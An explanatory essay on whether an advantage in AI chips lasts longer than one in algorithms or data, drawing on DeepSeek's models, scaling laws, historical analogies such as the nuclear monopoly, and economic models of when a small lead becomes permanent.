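# Whether an advantage in chips lasts longer than an advantage in algorithms or data

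## Compute, algorithms, data and the meaning of a lasting lead

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes computing hardware (compute), methods that turn computation into ability (algorithms), and data for the model to learn from. A company or country can lead its rivals in any of these, but the leads may not last equally long. A rival who reads about a new method can try it the same week, while more chips have to be manufactured. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that makes most sense if an advantage in chips lasts. Judging whether it does, and whether a small lead could become permanent, requires economics and history as much as computer science.

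### One training run

One example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer uses the model to predict each next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions.

Data here means the text a model is trained on. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train the model, which grows roughly with the model's size times the amount of text. Algorithms determine how much the model learns from each calculation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, praised two of DeepSeek's algorithmic improvements. One was a better way of handling the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results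 so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. The other extended a design called mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only part of the model, so that a bigger model doesn't need proportionally more calculations.

DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $6 million. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. The comparison is rough, since chips keep working for years after a run ends, but most of that hardware was clearly used for something other than the run. Some of it supplied experimental compute, which is used for trial runs that test research ideas and are never released to the public. The third use is inference compute, which runs a trained model, whether the model is answering customers or doing research itself.

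Little is known about how laboratories divide their chips among these uses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a press report that put research compute at a third of training compute, and called this the coarsest of their data. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as training, since the 10% estimate treats any run that did not feed into a public product as an experiment, however large.

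In January 2025 DeepSeek added a second stage of training and released the result as R1. In this stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems in mathematics or programming, a program scored the answers, and training strengthened whatever led to the right ones. A set of such tasks with automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment. It is a kind of data that developers have to build because they cannot simply collect it from the internet. A lead in compute matters less while the newest method is still cheap to use. Amodei thought this stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, which let several companies draw level for a while.

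Another important source of data for followers is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower learns from answers that the leader's compute made possible. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and the model's quality. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. At that rate, an extra $10 million would raise the $1 million model's score by about 21 points and the $100 million model's by less than one. The ratio of two developers' compute is therefore a much better guide to the gap between their models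 than the absolute difference.

Better algorithms shift the whole curve. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling it halves the cost, and the 40% model now costs $5 million. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds such improvements, many of which raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and a rare few by 10. If their effects multiply, four improvements of 1.2 and one of 2 together raise efficiency by a factor of about four.

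Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows each year differ widely. Amodei's team put the rate at 1.68-fold in 2020, and in 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold for pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. They also report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they include different things and partly because there is little good information on how much compute models since 2024 have used. The rate may also depend on model size. One estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' list is that pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Scale-dependent methods improve efficiency more when they are used with more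 compute, so a follower with few chips gains less from copying them.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with twice the chips and three times the efficiency of a rival has six times the effective compute. When training gets cheaper, companies usually don't cut their budgets because, as Amodei observes, they put the savings into a smarter model. An improvement that reaches all developers equally raises their effective compute without changing the ratio between them.

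Cunningham and colleagues treat data, which is not part of that product, as a separate input that could run short and limit capability. They also cite researchers who find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, and who therefore expect no such shortage.

### Time leads and ratio leads

People debating who is ahead often confuse two measures. A time lead is how many months the follower needs to match what the leader can do now. A ratio lead is how many times more of something, such as compute, the leader has than the follower at a given moment.

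If the thing in question grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^L over L years. A follower who is L years behind on the same path therefore faces a ratio of

R = g^L

and solving for L turns a ratio back into years:

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A leader with four times the follower's compute and equally efficient methods is then ahead by ln(4)/ln(12) = 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months. If the leader's methods are also twice as efficient, it has eight times the follower's effective compute and a lead of ten months. The lead shrinks to 3.3 months if the follower has the more efficient methods instead.

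The result is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, which is the number the estimates disagree about. With training compute growing fourfold a year throughout:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | What a fourfold lead is worth | Ratio that matches a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4-fold | 12 months | 2.0 |
| 1.68-fold | 6.7-fold | 8.7 months | 2.6 |
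| 3-fold | 12-fold | 6.7 months | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 4.5 months | 6.3 |

Faster progress shortens the lead that the same stock of chips provides, as long as the follower shares in the progress. The result depends heavily on that condition, because the formulas assume that both sides grow at the same steady rate.

The conversion also helps assess claims about particular models. Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, a delay of that length should cut the cost of matching a model by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 without any special breakthrough. Amodei used similar reasoning to call DeepSeek's low cost "on-trend at best". The reasoning is sound, but the inputs are weak because one of the models compared was Anthropic's own, and Amodei gave its cost only as a few tens of millions of dollars.

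Expressing a capability lead in months or years also requires a way to measure capability. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Two models with the same score can be good at different things.

### What "durable" means

A durable lead persists even though the follower invests, copies and adapts, but it need not last for ever. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage. In the second case, feedback widens an economic lead until the follower cannot restore balance on any timescale that matters strategically. The term "decisive economic advantage" describes a capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to use it.

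People often use "lasting" to cover three separate questions. One is how soon a follower can get the same asset by buying it, stealing it, copying it or developing it independently. The answer differs for a chip, a training method and a collection of text.

How long a lead lasts also depends on whether it helps the leader extend it. A better model may speed up the research behind the next one, or earn the money to buy more chips. Even a follower that copies quickly may then fail to catch up, because by the time it has what the leader had last year, the leader has moved further ahead. The extreme case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution makes AI progress speed up with no additional human labour or compute.

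A lead may also stop mattering once the follower is good enough. A customer whose work lies entirely within the 40% of tasks that the cheaper model can solve gains nothing from the model that solves 60%. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union built a bomb, long before the Soviet arsenal equalled the American one. But a lead of a few months may have permanent effects if the leader uses those months to stop everybody else.

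### Where the question came from

The argument was at first mainly about software, not chips. In blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects those posts and a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected that an AI able to redesign its own basic architecture could go from well below human ability to far above it, in less than a week by Hanson's summary. Hanson, an economist, found that speed the hardest part to believe, since it left other teams no time to react. He also doubted that intelligence was a single thing that one insight could improve. He argued that a capable system needs many separate skills, that the rest of the world is improving those skills too, and that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up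 the income from selling them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the feared outcome its usual name in 2014. A "decisive strategic advantage", in the definition that Sytsma quotes, is a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argued that a constant lead in time could produce an enormous gap in ability. For example, an AI project might need nine months to get from human level to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the runner-up starts six months later, the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the runner-up's system reaches the point of self-improvement.

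Many people thought such a sudden jump unlikely and expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was possible even in that case. A country thirty years ahead of all others during the industrial era could probably have conquered them. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that size. A company that hoarded its ideas might keep such a lead.

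About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the central step because the original argument had confused leads in ideas with leads in clock time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. The conversion formula gives the same result, since a fourfold lead worth 6.7 months is worth only about 20 days if everyone progresses ten times as fast.

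The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". If it does, the relevant measure is the growing distance between the cars. Kokotajlo also still thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be far enough ahead.

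By the mid-2020s the question had moved from thought experiments into policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and presented this as a contest with China. Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them. Without those chips, Amodei argued, China would fall behind at least for a time, and because AI systems can help make better AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

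Amodei offered this as a possibility and supported it with a single clause about AI improving AI. Anthropic also stands to gain if a competitor has fewer chips. The claim holds only if chips are hard to replace with cleverer methods or copied data and the resulting lead grows faster than a follower can close it, and either condition could be true without the other.

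## Why chips may be harder to copy than methods or data

Economists call a chip a rival good because one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. While a chip runs one company's training job, it can't run another's, so a competitor who wants the same computing power needs another chip. Stealing a chip provides only that one chip. Making chips takes a long chain of specialised suppliers, from the builders of chip-printing machines to the factories that add memory, and a newcomer needs years to rebuild any link in it.

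A method is information, so any number of developers can use it at once. Rivals can learn it from published papers, employees who change jobs, open models whose design they can inspect, and sometimes theft. One leaked document may improve every training run a rival does afterwards. Even just knowing that something works helps rivals choose which experiments to use their compute on.

Data is as easy to copy as a method but easier to keep private. A company can serve millions of customers without any outsider seeing what they typed. It can also pay experts to write training tasks and never show them to anyone, although many developers buy their tasks on an open market. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build reinforcement learning environments. The interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned around $300,000 for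 a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. A customer who wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much. Some laboratories build environments themselves, partly to hide what they are training for. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that several laboratories mostly stopped hiring the data contractor Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it, also to keep their training private.

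Without an exclusive contract, a vendor can sell the same environment to the leader and to its rivals. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* names at least nine American companies that supply Chinese laboratories. Some of these laboratories reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because those are known to be good. A second sale costs the vendor almost nothing, and the product loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a strong incentive to sell it widely and soon. Even under an exclusive contract, some of the knowledge reaches other buyers, because experts who have built one environment avoid the same mistakes in the next. Chinese laboratories' spending is substantial, but the amount is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for the six largest,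 which covers data services of all kinds.

A follower with money but few chips can therefore buy much of the leader's training material. Using it is harder, because training on a single task takes about $2,400 of compute, according to an estimate that Barber and Denain quote.

### Six months of secrecy against four times the chips

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival learns each new method six months after the leader. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader's methods are always 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's, which is equivalent to having 1.7 times the compute. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the advantage is equivalent to 3.2 times the compute. The advantage doesn't grow while the pace of discovery is steady, because the rival learns an old method for every new one the leader finds.

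| Rival learns methods after | Worth in compute if efficiency triples yearly | Worth in compute if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 9 times | 100 times |

A compute lead, measured as a ratio, has no such ceiling. The leader can have four or forty times as many chips as its rival if it has the money and enough chips are available, and if both sides quadruple their compute every year, the ratio stays the same. To get the equivalent of ten times the compute from secrecy alone, the leader would have to keep every method secret for one year in the fast case and about 25 months in the slow one.

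The rival in this example only copies others' methods, which overstates the leader's advantage. Scale-dependent methods would have the opposite effect if the rival has few chips, because it would gain less from copying them. The length of the lag before the rival catches up on methods matters more than either of these. If the lag is two years, a lead in methods is worth more than most plausible leads in chips.

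Evidence from past models supports the argument only in part. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

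But the differences between companies were often much larger than 1.7 or 3.2. On these estimates, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. The company figures reflect good data and strong teacher models as well as secret methods, and the largest gaps appeared among small models. The 5,000-fold rise also measures growth over time rather than the gap between rivals at one moment. So the study is good evidence that a developer needs a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how long an advantage in compute lasts.

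### Ageing chips and well-kept secrets

One objection is that chips go out of date. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many calculations each year, so after three years the same money buys 2.7 times as many. Developers are also buying far more chips each year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in frontier training compute at about 4.1-fold a year. A leader with four times its rival's compute would lose that lead in about a year if it stopped buying chips and the rival kept up this pace.

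Because chips become outdated, the advantage lies in continued access to new ones, not in a stockpile. A country that loses access and can get only three-year-old designs pays 2.7 times as much for each calculation as a country with new ones, and the gap widens every year it stays with the same design.

The opposite objection is that companies can keep methods secret for much longer than six months. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a leading company may keep secret its data, algorithms, and tricks that work only with its own combination of models, hardware and software. If it does so for two years, the bottom row of the table applies and the case for chips is in doubt.

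The limited evidence suggests shorter lags. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies in which open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched expensive proprietary ones, often within a year. One estimate from October 2025 put the average delay at around three months. Developers of open models usually have less compute as well, so a gap of a few months means their methods can't be years behind, unless they closed most of the gap by distillation. These comparisons cover only released models, though. A method that a laboratory uses only for its own research could stay secret for longer, although, as Hanson argued, long secrecy is expensive.

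### Diminishing returns and the "meek models"

A more fundamental objection is that even if the leader keeps its advantage in chips, its models may not stay far ahead. Each further tenfold increase in compute improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models with small budgets, which they call "meek", will therefore approach the performance of the best ones.

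Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They take the following scaling law from earlier research, where C is effective compute:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Doubling C takes away about 10% of whatever loss remains above the floor.

Now let two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 calculations. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year although its budget never changes. The frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold every year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years, with C₀ as the starting compute, is

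1070 × [(3.9^t C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, the frontier developer's faster. The gap opens at first and then closes:

| Years since the start | Frontier budget as a multiple of the meek one | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (peak) | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | about 200 million | 0.03 |

By year 15, the frontier developer is spending 200 million times as much as in year one, but its advantage in loss is about a quarter as large. The date of the peak depends on the scaling law. Under an older estimate, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

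In the same equations, the time lead grows without limit. On similar assumptions, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that the meek developer progresses at about 55% of the frontier developer's speed, so it needs roughly 18 years to reach what the frontier developer reached in ten. The gap in loss still closes, because the extra years of progress make less and less difference to loss.

Because loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is, Gundlach and colleagues also converted it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The gap in scores again opens and later closes. The frontier model's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps that all have to succeed.

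For people who only want to use a model, the gap closes much faster. On the most cautious estimate that Gundlach and colleagues found, the price of running a model of a given quality falls about ninefold a year. Being able to afford a model ten times larger is like having 100 times as much training compute behind it. But someone must train the larger model and be willing to share it, and a country that the leader refuses to serve would benefit only through open models.

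The market data fit this distinction. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best cheap models, at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (pieces of text), had quickly caught up with the best models overall on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they call those data inconclusive.

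They also say the assumption most likely to fail is that all models learn to imitate one fixed body of human text. Models can learn only so much from that text, so they would all end up near the same ceiling. A model trained by reinforcement learning, or on data generated by other models, may have no ceiling nearby.

### When the result depends on the metric

A year later Fogelson and colleagues, among them all three who made the original argument, worked out how far it extends. Let one developer's effective compute grow a-fold a year and another's b-fold, with b larger than a. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if

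P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0

as t grows, for every such a and b and every starting compute C₀. Otherwise the measure is "mighty".

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given some mild conditions on its shape. If the two developers' compute grows as b^t and a^t, the logarithms are t log b and t log a, which still drift apart. Taking the logarithm again gives log t + log log b and log t + log log a, which differ by a constant. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. When compute rises a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 calculations, log log C only goes from 3.83 to 4.09. In practice, then, the gap closes only if performance has a ceiling.

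Both kinds of measure often apply to the same ability. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues projected METR's earlier trend, a doubling every seven months, for a frontier developer and a meek one that start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, both developers' models would be able to do nearly all one-hour tasks by 2033, with success rates less than three percentage points apart. The models' time horizons, however, would be about 67 hours for the meek developer and 14,000 hours for the frontier developer. The projection is an illustration, not a forecast, and both results come from the same curve. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to a company that wants to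 hand over a year-long project.

A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer helps a chess program beat humans, though it still helps it beat other programs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that where only rank counts, as in a contract that goes to the best model, the leader can win every time with a tiny advantage. Much of military competition probably works like this. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is closer to beating humans at chess, because most of the harm comes from crossing a threshold, and cheap models may cross it a few years after the best ones do.

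Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute can sustain a lasting gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but only delays the rival in abilities that have one. In the second case, the rival catches up only if it still shares in some steady progress, and export controls aim to deny it the hardware part of that progress. The rival may also catch up too late, because a leader could do a lot with ten years of advantage.

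### Whether user data reinforces itself

Some people in business have argued that data rather than compute gives the lasting advantage. An article in Fortune (2024) said that neither clever algorithms nor big budgets had protected any AI company from its competitors, but that records of how people use the models might. More users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes a similar argument based on Google Search, and says market power comes more from controlling future data than from the size of existing collections.

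*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this loop mathematically, with two firms that compete for customers in every period. A product's value is its basic quality plus whatever the firm has learned from past customers, up to some maximum. When lessons from one customer improve the product for all, as with traffic predictions in Google Maps, the firm that wins one period in the model wins every later one. This result appears to show that the loop creates a permanent lead.

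The firm with more data doesn't always win, however. Firms in the model can sell below cost to attract customers, and a firm with more left to learn from each customer can afford a larger subsidy. An entrant with little data and a better algorithm may therefore overtake the incumbent. The model assumes that staying in business costs nothing, but companies that train frontier models have high ongoing costs, so the model probably makes overtaking look easier than it is.

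When a product learns about one customer, it becomes harder for that customer to replace but no better for the next buyer, as with a thermostat that knows its owner's habits. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, applied this to language models that a business has adapted to its own work. The more its employees use such a model, the harder it becomes to switch supplier. This protects the supplier's existing revenue but does little to win new customers or make the underlying model more capable.

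Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, add several conditions for a lasting advantage from data: the data must matter a great deal to the product and keep its value, and rivals must have no good substitute for it and no way to copy the improvements it produces. Language model developers can't easily meet the last two conditions, because rivals can buy training tasks and learn from their models' outputs. Hagiu also thinks that public datasets and open models weaken an incumbent's advantage, and that truly unique customer data is rare. The technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, doubts that ChatGPT's usage data is worth much, because 80% of its users use it at most a couple of times a week.

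The case for user data is stronger where rare situations matter. In driver assistance, most of the economic value lies in the last fraction of a percent of accuracy, and reaching it takes an enormous number of test miles. Coding agents may be similar. According to Barber and Denain, coding-tool companies such as Cursor can turn their users' work into training tasks, and a competitor can't easily buy a record of thousands of real projects going wrong. User data also matters in search, where Hagiu and Wright think Google probably enjoys real network effects even though switching to Bing is free. Still, the feedback loop between users and data mostly decides which company gets the customers, and a rival government that wants a capable model doesn't need to win customers.

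### Bombs, chips and battleships

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, although it had looked durable. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. But the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. Finding uranium, building a reactor and building a plant to process the fuel took up much of the four years.

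The method leaked, and the need for the physical input delayed the Soviet Union, as we would expect from the argument about chips. But the delay lasted only four years for a government that was prepared to spend almost anything. In 1950 the United States had around 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only about five, but those five already made an American attack far riskier, so the gap had begun to close on the measure that mattered most.

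The Soviet Union had much less success copying chips than copying the bomb. Intel released its 8080 processor in 1974, and Soviet engineers had a working clone by the end of the decade, but by then Intel was selling the more powerful 8086. The engineers could take a chip apart and trace its circuits, but they could not learn from the circuits how pure the chemicals had to be or how to control thousands of steps on a production line. An old bomb design still deters, but a copied chip has to compete with whatever the leader is making by then, so copying one generation at a time kept the Soviet Union behind.

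Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) extends the point to weapons. It argues that as weapons became more complex, latecomers lost the advantage many scholars assumed they had from using the leader's research for free. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship three years later. China, by contrast, was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), also by Gilli and Gilli, notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Plans and stolen files don't provide the experience needed to get below that.

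China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, so the difficulty was temporary. Legal barriers may also explain part of the delay. A reply in The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), pointed to export controls and intellectual property law, which keep a latecomer from buying the parts and tools it needs to make a copy.

Making advanced chips, like making jet engines, clearly depends on practical skill that is hard to copy. Training methods are harder to classify. A competent team can implement mixture of experts from a paper, but running tens of thousands of chips together for months without wasting money takes practice that no paper can replace. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same company suggests that even companies that have a method don't always get the most out of it. If AI development comes to depend more on this kind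 of practical skill, leads in method will last longer than the six months in the example.

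## Economic models of when a small lead becomes permanent

Copying shrinks a lead, but a leader can also use its lead to get further ahead. In the RAND study that defined decisive economic advantage, Sytsma modeled both effects together to see which is stronger. The study concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable work a human can do. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc of allies.

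### How three gaps feed one another

The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology is how productive a worker or an AI system is, deployment is the amount of AI labour the economy uses, and hardware is the chips, data centres and power available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead.

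Once any head start has worn off, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

yearly change in Δx = λx Δx + β Δz

yearly change in Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz

yearly change in Δh = μ Δy + λh Δh

Δx is the gap in technology, Δz in deployment, Δh in hardware and Δy in income. The three λs are the rates at which the gaps change by themselves. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests, and a λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, ρ how much better technology widens that use, and μ how much extra hardware a richer economy buys.

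Hardware can also cap deployment. If the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, deployment is pulled back in the model, and the economy learns only from the AI labour it can run. Δh then replaces Δz in the first equation. If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the gap in running AI labour.

Therefore, λx reflects a rival's copying of methods, β reflects the value of user data, and Δh, λh and μ reflect the advantage in chips.

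### Three ways for a lead to grow

A head start sets the initial size of the gaps, but only the coefficients determine whether they later shrink or grow. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for any case in which the gaps grow, even if the lead is still small.

The simplest way for a small lead to become permanent is self-improving technology, where λx > 0 and the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. But λx is net of the follower's copying, so even if AI sped up its own development, λx could still be negative if the follower copied fast enough.

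A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through a loop between learning and deployment. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader somehow holds its technology gap at 1. Its deployment gap rises until leakage balances it, at ρ/|λz|. That much extra deployment supports a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If the result is greater than 1, the loop gives back more than went in, and the lead grows. The condition is

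βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, this loop can't run freely. The leader has to turn its higher income into more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI and learn more. The same reasoning gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma made up several cases to illustrate different views of AI's future, and three of them show how this reinvestment condition works. The last column describes the logarithmic gap in the long run and comes from solving the equations for scarce hardware and quick investment.

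| Case | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | −0.25 × −0.24 = 0.060 | halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 | −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015 | halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | −0.2 × −0.10 = 0.02 | doubles every 4.5 years |

In the "stable gap" case, the lead fades so slowly that a fourfold lead would still be about 2.4-fold after 20 years. For a government in the follower's position, this would be little different from a permanent lead. In the "development flywheel" case, a 1.5-fold lead grows to 2.25-fold after four and a half years, fivefold after nine and 26-fold after thirteen and a half. Despite its name, this case depends on reinvestment, because hardware soon limits deployment.

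A hardware shortage can also hold the leader back. If the leader in the "stable gap" case had spare hardware, the learning loop would apply instead. With ρ at 0.4, the comparison would then be 0.08 against 0.0225, so the lead would grow.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained ground in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

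Sytsma used a hundredfold income gap by year 20 as a benchmark for extreme outcomes. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its yearly hardware budget would be ten times the follower's whole income.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast / slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast / slow investment |
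|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

The lead faded in roughly 20% of runs regardless of the length of the head start, though a longer head start made the hundredfold gap more likely. The fade rate had to stay about the same because, in the model's equations, the size of the initial gap has no influence on whether it grows. The simulations are therefore no evidence that a short lead in the real world is as dangerous as a long one.

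A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of these (96%). Of the rest, 80 (4%) came from reinvestment in hardware and only two from the learning loop alone. Learning loops usually hit a hardware limit before the gap became extreme, and reinvestment then took over. According to Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-improving technology, and some runs took only three. Without it, the median was 14.5 years.

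The remaining runs, about 28%, diverged without reaching the benchmark. In these, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. They meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage, but few people would call such a small, slow-growing lead decisive.

### How the sampled ranges shaped the result

The study's shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values represent self-improving technology, and in this model they always make the lead grow. The chosen range alone therefore made about 62% of runs diverge.

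About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, nearly four in five, ended in a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, 82 did, or about one in twenty. A reader who gives self-improving technology (a positive λx) a one-in-four chance, but accepts everything else, would get a hundredfold gap in about 24% of runs instead of 51%, so the study is much better evidence of what the outcome depends on than of how likely it is.

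The top of the range, 0.5, rests on a weak calculation. Sytsma took an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast. He also assumed that half of that progress would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive the follower's copying. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. This is the speed at which the leader would pull away, whatever the size of its lead, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only if the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. The same speed would imply a higher λx if the lead were smaller and a lower one if it were larger, so the calculation doesn't settle where the range should end.

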